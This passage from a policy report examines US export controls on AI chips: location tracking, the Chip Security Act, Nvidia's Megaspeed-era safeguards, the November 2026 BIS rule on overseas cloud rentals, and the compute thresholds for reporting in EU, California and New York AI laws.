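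The table compares pings and inspections with a sworn inventory, in which the owner declares under oath which chips it has and where.

| | Ping | Site inspection | Sworn inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Servers and software, then little per check | Staff and travel for every visit | Almost nothing for the government |
| **Accuracy** | A radius of hundreds of kilometers, as often as needed | Exact, on the day of the visit | As good as the owner's word |
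| **Privacy** | Shows a chip's identity and general area | Lets outsiders into the building | Shows what the owner declares |
| **How to cheat** | Extract the key, or stay offline | Show the inspector replicas | Lie |

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a buyer has removed a tenth of its chips, checking 30 random positions has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ chance of finding at least one missing chip, or about 96 percent. If only 1 percent are missing, the sample has to be around 300 for a similar chance. But this assumes that an inspector can tell a working chip from a dummy. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that companies can pass an audit with non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector can detect replicas by having each sampled chip sign a random number on the spot, as in the ping.

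Scher and Thiergart point out that a government can start inspections without waiting for new chips or software. But inspections need the consent of the country where the data center is located, and China withheld that consent for supercomputers until 1998.

A false statement in a sworn inventory can turn a compliance failure into a crime, which may deter an established company but would do little to deter a shell company. A newer weakness of video inspections is that a cheat could use AI to generate the video, according to the IAPS comparison.

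IAPS suggests checking chips with pings first, then using a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. Feldgoise also sees inspections as a supplement to pings. This seems the most sensible approach, because pings are cheap enough to use on every connected chip and inspections can resolve cases where the ping results are ambiguous.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would have required advanced AI chips to include "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A month later, CNAS (2025) recommended a milder measure: software that would let a chip's owner prove it was not in China without revealing which of the owner's data centers held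 it.

Early critics doubted that anyone could track chips on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that it would take vast infrastructure and international cooperation that did not exist. It also argued that a location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This second objection has held up better, because a ping can show that a chip is in Singapore but not who is renting it or what it is computing. Building chip features that check workloads is a separate and harder problem.

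The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, supporters cited a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. They also cited a case that month in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill the same month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

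Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said of the idea, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. But Nvidia had announced its own monitoring software three months before the association wrote its objection, and Transformer reports successful demonstrations with H100s.

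Calling chip tracking "infeasible" was therefore too strong, but calling it "untested" was partly fair. The demonstrations involved owners who wanted the system to work. A legal requirement has to work on chips whose owners want to defeat it, and there is no large-scale public test of that.

The version that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach to the defense bill would leave the Commerce Department much discretion. Eastland reports that it would direct the department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Infobae, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill accepts site inspections, sworn statements or pings. CSET had recommended that the department initially accept any method that met CSET's four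 criteria, but it judged that inventory tools did not meet them. If the department lets companies choose sworn statements, the law could add paperwork without making smuggling much harder.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's new safeguards

The bill gained support in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States for allegedly smuggling chips to China, according to an NBC News report cited by Infobae. According to El Español, Reuters reported that an executive who worked at Megaspeed allegedly arranged at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says it complies with export control law and will cooperate with US authorities.

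Jensen Huang's brief resignation on November 12 followed reports of a relationship with that executive. For export compliance, the concern is whether the relationship affected how Nvidia dealt with a customer under investigation. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. That sequence does not show that the contact caused the move or was improper. According to Eastland, President Trump, whose administration decides on Nvidia's export licenses, helped arrange Huang's return. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about what he knew of chip diversion.

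Nvidia announced its new safeguards on November 30, three days before that hearing. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, some overseas AI-focused cloud providers must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery and limit the types and quantities of chips it exports. It created the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to Huang and the board.

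Fleet Intelligence began as an optional product. Before its release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described software that customers could install to monitor their chips, which would also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Each chip carries a digital certificate from the factory. The software collects data on power use, temperature, hardware condition and network delay, signs them with that certificate and sends them to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*. It combines an inventory tool with a form of ping, and may be more secure than the inventory tools that CSET rejected. It also gives Nvidia far more information than a simple ping would, including how hard the chips are working, which a cloud provider may not want its supplier to know.

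Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that American companies planned to make about 6.9 million AI chips in 2026 (276,000 divided by 0.04), so the tool's coverage was equivalent to less than 2 percent of that year's planned production. The requirement will increase coverage, but it applies to specialized cloud providers, not to resellers who divert shipments before the chips are installed. Site checks after delivery may do more to address such diversion if Nvidia carries out enough of them.

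Under this arrangement, as under the supercomputer controls, the seller examines the evidence first. Commerce Department audits would reduce this problem if officials could send their own pings, or at least see the raw replies.

Better tracking might have shown whether Megaspeed's chips stayed where Nvidia delivered them, but it would not have shown which companies were using them.

### Beijing's suspicions and the remote shut-off

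At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip that Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell in China again. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denied this, saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Beijing offered no public proof, and it had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of the H20, since China's Huawei sells a competing chip. But the suspicion had some basis, because a bill to put tracking in American chips was before Congress at the time.

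Location reporting and remote shut-off are technically separate. A chip can sign a random number for a server without giving the server any control over the chip. But a buyer who installs reporting software has to trust that a later update won't add a way to disable the chip. Publishing the code and letting buyers block updates would make that easier to trust, though buyers could then also keep old versions with known flaws.

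CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker, providing only that the bill may not be construed as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

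Foster wants something close to that. Infobae reports that he plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a license to operate and verify it before they connect. Whoever issues the licenses could disable a chip by refusing to renew its license. The argument for a shut-off is that tracking alone leaves a smuggled chip working. Officials may learn that the chip is in Shenzhen, but they can't retrieve it and can only pursue the people who sent it there. Nvidia argues against a shut-off mainly on security grounds, since an attacker who gained control of it could disable large numbers of chips belonging to lawful users. Foreign governments would also have reason to avoid chips that Washington could turn off in a dispute. These are strong objections to a shut-off, but they are much weaker when applied to a ping.

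### Two features built into commercial products

Nvidia has compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt phone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, which it could reassemble to listen to calls when it had legal authority. Use of the chip was voluntary, and few people adopted it. Buyers could get encryption without a government key, and foreign customers had even less reason to want a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip attached a field to each call that identified the key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected it, so a user could find a fake field that passed after about 65,000 tries. AT&T sold most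 of its Clipper phones to the government, and the program was effectively over by 1996.

Central banks did better with banknotes. Color copiers recognize a pattern of small rings on many notes and block copying. A group of central banks also developed software that detects images of banknotes and supplied it to makers of printers and image-editing programs, who adopted it voluntarily. Adobe put it into Photoshop in 2003 without telling its customers, some of whom found out when the program would not open a picture of a banknote. They complained, but customers did not switch to other software in large numbers.

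The main difference was the effect on honest buyers. Clipper gave a government access to the conversations the buyer wanted to protect. Banknote detection almost never interfered with legitimate work, and it sent no information to the central banks. Manufacturers had little to lose by adding it, and a reputation for helping counterfeiters would not have benefited them.

A ping falls between banknote detection and Clipper. It does not expose a customer's data or models, and an honest data center would hardly notice it. But unlike a copier, the chip reports to an outside party, which for most foreign buyers is an American company that answers to the US government. A design that proves only that a chip is not in a prohibited country would be closer to banknote detection, while a tool that also reports power use and workload levels is closer to Clipper. Buyers in 1993 could easily do without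 Clipper, but buyers of AI chips will have few good alternatives to Nvidia until Huawei or another supplier has chips to spare.

Banknote detection suggests that manufacturers will adopt such a feature, but it is weaker evidence that the feature will stop professionals. Banknote detection mainly deters casual counterfeiters who use office copiers. Someone moving $300 million of servers can afford engineers to attack a chip's key, and a method that works on one chip may work on every chip of that model.

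## Rules for renting compute across borders

A company barred from buying AI chips can rent them by sending its code and data to a data center in another country. The chips there train the model, and the company gets it back over the internet. Because the chips never move, checking their location reveals no violation. Chinese AI companies used this route openly for years before the United States clearly restricted it in November 2026.

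### Why companies could rent what they could not buy

US export law covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had long treated renting out computing power as none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In October 2023, BIS required a license for advanced chips going to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether this applied when the Chinese company only rented the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, where data centers sold computing power to Chinese customers.

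Renting compute across borders grew into a large business. The analyst Dylan Patel said in January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel also named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

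BIS first addressed only part of the problem. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that a data center training models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that a year later BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license for advanced chips wherever they operate. In the summer of 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to buy an H100 but could apparently rent hundreds of them from a local data center without one.

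One argument for renting out compute rather than selling chips is that a provider can cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached Shenzhen. This argument holds only if the provider knows enough about the customer to decide when to cut off access.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows much more about how much compute a customer uses than about what the customer does with it. Its billing records show who pays, which chips the customer reserved and for how long, so it can calculate the largest training run the customer could have carried out. Power use and network traffic give clues about the type of work. Training usually keeps chips under a steady load for days or weeks while they exchange data constantly, whereas the load on chips that answer users' requests tends to rise and fall with the time of day.

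A customer's data and code are normally private. A provider that rents out whole servers usually can't see which programs run on them, and it may have promised not to look, so it can't reliably tell a model that writes advertisements from one that writes malware. A customer can hide more by renting through a reseller, or by splitting its work among several providers so that none sees all of it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for providers that take account of these limits:

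- securing, which means protecting customers' models and the data center itself from theft and attack
- record keeping, so that governments can find out who uses large amounts of compute
- verifying, for example by checking a customer's statement about the size of a training run
- enforcing, by refusing or cutting off customers who break the rules.

Providers have a commercial reason to take on the security role, because customers will pay for it, but they lose customers when they enforce the rules. Supercomputer exporters had the same conflict of interest when the US government left them to monitor their own buyers. A provider that rents out most of its chips to one Chinese company has more to lose than those exporters did.

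### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers much as banks do. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and identify the customer's owners. They would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

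The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Trump signed the first, on customer checks, on his last full day in office in January 2021. Biden signed the second, which added the reports on AI training, in October 2023. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. The customer checks could still have gone ahead, because they were based on Trump's 2021 order.

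Even a final rule would have missed much of the Southeast Asian market, because a Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia chips was neither an American provider nor a reseller for one. The November 2026 rule covers foreign data centers through the chips inside them, but according to National Law Review, its text does not cover data centers in the United States. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia without triggering the rule.

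### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS released the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

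The rule also covers chips that a data center already owns. If the operator starts using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, which needs a license even though the chips don't move. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the equipment, even if someone else imported it.

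For the H100, with its TPP of about 15,800, the limit works out at

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds. At 40 percent of their full speed, 760 H100s would perform

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

operations in that time, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have been enough for a strong model in 2024. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so 760 of them could have done it in about five months. It is far too little to compete with the largest labs, since OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

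A data center reaches the limit with fewer chips if it uses Nvidia's newer models. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or four racks of the GB300 system would exceed it. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice that much compute every year without a license.

An operator can apply this limit without looking at a customer's code, because it knows how many chips it has assigned to each one.

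### Linked data centers and divided customers

BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings. Large cloud providers connect many of their sites in roughly this way, so some may have to count Chinese customers' use across a whole region or more.

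According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not settle whether operators must add up the compute they rent to different restricted customers. If each customer counts separately, a data center could rent 750 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license, but if the totals are combined, the second such customer would take it over the limit.

A Chinese lab might also rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, because the limit applies to what each data center or linked group provides, not to a customer's total. The lab would have trouble training one large model on chips so far apart, but it could use them for separate experiments and for answering users' requests, which together take up most of a large lab's compute. The rule is therefore better at stopping a company from renting one big cluster than at limiting its total compute.

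### Indirect access and ownership

The rule also covers renting through a friendly company in a third country, at least on paper. BIS counts compute as provided "for" a Chinese company if the direct customer trains models for that company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. The last condition is very broad. An Indonesian start-up that rents 800 H100s and sells a model to a Chinese retailer might meet it, even if the retailer never uses the data center.

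The supplier must obtain the data center's customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. These checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Without this presumption, suppliers could avoid the license requirement by asking no questions, because the requirement depends on what they know. BIS used a similar presumption for foundries in 2025.

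Each company in the chain now depends on answers from the next. A server maker has to ask the data center about its tenants, and the data center may have to ask those tenants about their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators a right to this information.

BIS also maintains that some rentals were illegal before November. It reads the 2023 rule as already requiring a license if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of the data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, by contrast, says that serving Chinese companies from these data centers was not illegal until November 16. BIS can argue that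 its old guidance concerned providing compute as a service, while the 2023 rule concerned exporting the chips. That distinction is defensible, but less convincing because BIS did not announce it three years earlier.

Nvidia seems to have prepared for a test of this kind. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). But if Chinese customers pay less per chip than other customers, a provider could meet this condition and still rent them more than half of its compute.

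### The 90-day deadline and the recommender exemption

The rule does not exempt existing contracts. A data center that already provides a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must have a license by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million TPP limit.

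The deadline is tight because BIS and the other departments normally have up to 90 days to decide on an application. An operator that applied on the first day could expect an answer barely in time, but one that first has to investigate who owns its customers may not get an answer before the deadline.

BIS made one exception, for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A shopping site can use rented chips to choose which shoes to show a customer, and a social media company can use them to choose the next video. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exception doesn't apply if the system also generates new content.

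The exemption spares a large commercial use of AI chips that has little obvious military value. Providers will also find it the hardest part of the rule to check, because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. Long training runs might show up in the power and network data, but shorter experiments could easily go unnoticed. Providers will have to rely largely on what customers tell them unless customers let them inspect the software.

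### Licenses for five countries, the UAE and some chip designers

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a summary in National Law Review (2026), the reports must list the quantity and TPP of the chips, the parties to the sale, their parent companies and any other end users.

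The exemption covers only the license for the destination. A Microsoft data center in Malaysia can receive chips without that license, but it still needs a license to serve Chinese companies above the 12 million TPP limit. WilmerHale confirms that the data center control has no exception for American operators.

When BIS decides on a license for one of the five countries, it considers how well the country enforces export controls and how closely it works with BIS. BIS may also add countries to the list. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and that companies could end up on the Entity List, which restricts their access to US goods. The five governments therefore have a reason to police their data centers, even though the rule places its legal duties on companies.

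Holland & Knight also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. US rules already required licenses for most Middle Eastern countries, so the exception is probably the more important change.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power by designing chips and having a foreign foundry make them. It removes some of the ways a foundry could show that these companies' chips were not controlled AI chips. Approved and authorized designers keep their easier access to foundries, but Israeli companies can't qualify as authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that BIS has not already approved.

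### The legal basis and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have the legal power to impose all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, and WilmerHale doubts that this clearly covers a foreign company renting out chips. BIS responds by regulating how the chips are used after export. Its case for doing so is fairly strong for a new shipment to a data center that plans to serve Chinese customers, but weaker for an operator that imported its chips lawfully and has kept the same customers. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licenses for those operators would lift.

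The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this doubt. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and that the House passed it. It had not become law when BIS issued the rule, and it was not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders reportedly agreed to attach to the defense bill in December. BIS had urged Congress to pass it, which makes it harder to argue now that BIS already had the power to control remote access.

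Few operators are likely to test the question in court, because they need BIS's goodwill for their next chip order and the 2018 act exempts export rules from much of the usual judicial review. Commerce also relied on the act to issue the rule without asking for comments first, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. A future administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule, unless Congress writes its main provisions into law.

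### How companies and governments reacted

Nvidia had argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, but after the rule came out, the company stopped more shipments than the rule prohibited. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A cautious supplier might well suspend shipments until it knew how to get a license and what evidence BIS would accept about a data center's customers.

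Cloud providers in the region complained that they didn't know how to apply either, and one executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution". Aolani, a Singapore company that had agreed to supply compute to ByteDance, was reportedly losing about $500 million in bank credit because its chips might not arrive. The rule can therefore stop a data center by cutting off its financing, even before BIS has refused any licenses.

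Malaysia had started to respond before the rule appeared. Its trade ministry said that it would not let anyone use Malaysia to get around export controls and that it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. The trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would help reveal data centers that have imported more chips than they are running. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected US restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and planned data centers in Southeast Asia.

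Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, promised to help legitimate businesses keep their access to AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore neither endorsed nor attacked the rule.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests, without specifying them.

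### Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf chip deals

The United Arab Emirates had already tried a more cooperative approach. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose ties to China had worried American officials. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment such as Huawei's. After working out the terms with both governments, the two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement on security and compliance with US trade rules.

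G42 got access to American chips and cloud services, Microsoft got a large new market, and the US government got security commitments from a company it could not easily regulate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. Microsoft would therefore not have to rely on Emirati courts. But the arrangement made Microsoft responsible for policing a company it had just invested in, much as cloud providers police their own customers.

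The US government still had to license the chips. In November 2025, Microsoft said that the Biden administration had allowed it to bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September.

Trump's agreements of May 2025 were much larger. The UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, prevent diversion, and finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each chip has a TPP of 54,000, each company's maximum is about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the 790 million that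 the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries through 2027.

These deals can go further than a general rule, because the host government agrees to the terms and can help enforce them. They can also cover the physical security of a site or the protection of model weights, which the November rule barely covers. But outsiders know little about the terms and can't judge whether the parties are keeping them. The deals also favor countries with a lot to offer in return. The UAE could promise to pay for American data centers, which Indonesia and Thailand would find difficult.

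Singapore may get its own version. On December 1, 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the country's cooperation with the new rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). A published standard that any operator could meet would be fairer to smaller countries than a series of private deals.

### Privacy, sovereignty and enforcement

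The customer checks give suppliers information that data centers would rather keep private. An operator may have to tell a server maker who its customers are and who owns them, even though the server maker also sells to the operator's competitors. This would be especially awkward if the supplier were Google, which both sells AI chips and rents out compute. Operators could disclose less to suppliers by giving the details to an independent auditor, who would tell the supplier only whether the customers passed. It is unclear whether BIS would consider that "sufficient information". The rule does not require providers to read customers' data, so the privacy concerns are mostly commercial, though the recommender exemption could create pressure for closer inspection.

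The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. A Malaysian company may now break American law by renting out chips it owns, in Malaysia, to a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve. The US government can reply that the company accepted conditions when it bought controlled chips, but operators that bought theirs before November did not knowingly accept this one, and they have few alternatives to American chips.

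The United States also depends on help from the countries it is regulating, and it has to help them in return. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and later asked for American help in getting information from Supermicro, the US server maker. Teo said Singapore received very little from the company.

BIS may have too few people to enforce the rule. In 2023 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. It now has to decide on licenses for five more countries, process urgent applications from existing data centers and read monthly reports on American-owned ones. Earlier in 2026 it postponed the deadline for chip designers partly because it needed more time for their applications. Officials eventually stopped reading the user logs that the supercomputer rules required buyers to keep.

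Politics adds to the difficulty. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen that before. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for acting too late on Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China.

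The rule partly makes up for BIS's small staff by making suppliers do much of the enforcement work. Even without an inspector present, Nvidia has reason to stop shipping to a data center that won't identify its customers, because it could lose far more from a violation than from one canceled order. This should work well for new chips from large suppliers, but it gives BIS much less control over an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

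## Compute thresholds and what AI labs must report

The compute thresholds in AI safety laws are based on how many operations a lab uses to train a single model, whereas the 12 million TPP limit on rented compute is based on how fast a customer's chips can run. A lab that passes the threshold must tell a government or the public about the model, and in the EU the lab must also test and secure the model. None of these laws caps the size of a training run.

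### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a lab can estimate training compute (*C*) from the number of parameters in the model (*P*), which are essentially its weights, and the number of tokens in its training text (*D*). Tokens are words or pieces of words. The usual approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. They then need about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

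6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is well above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but only about a third of 10²⁶, the usual threshold in US laws. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *P* should count only the parameters used.

A lab can also start from its chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would train the same model in about 105 days:

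10,000 × (9.1 × 10⁶) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission accepts any method that the lab believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A lab that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵, even if it estimated carefully.

What counts as training matters more than the choice of formula. The Commission wants labs to include all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a lab has a model generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count safety tests or failed experiments. If it uses distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, it also need not count the compute used to train the parent.

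### What each law requires

The table covers one US order that is no longer in force and three laws.

| | Main trigger | Who receives reports | Main deadlines | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a very large cluster | Federal government | Before a large training run | None of its own |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Two weeks to notify | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
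| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for a serious incident, 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for a serious incident, 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million |

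President Biden's order required labs to notify the government before a training run above the threshold, describe their security and share the results of safety tests, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The separate threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second, according to Ansari. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month at 40 percent of full speed. The government could therefore have learned about a cluster before anyone used it to train a reportable model.

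The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. If a model is trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, or images or video from text, the Commission generally treats it as a general-purpose model. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

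A lab has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Labs plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run. The notice may therefore be due before training ends. A lab can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept a lab's safeguards as a reason to exempt the model.

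Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice for these duties, consulting companies and other groups, and submitted it to the Commission on July 10, 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for labs with systemic-risk models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined to sign. Meta therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the duties.

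Consulting labs on the code gave them a chance to soften the standard the Commission will hold them to, but the Commission also needs their technical knowledge. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The legal duties apply whether or not a lab signs the code, which limits how much a lab can gain from a weak one.

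Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, because the law covers any lab that offers its model in the EU.

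California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. The law requires large labs to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The lab chooses most of the plan's content but is then legally required to follow it. If it changes the plan materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

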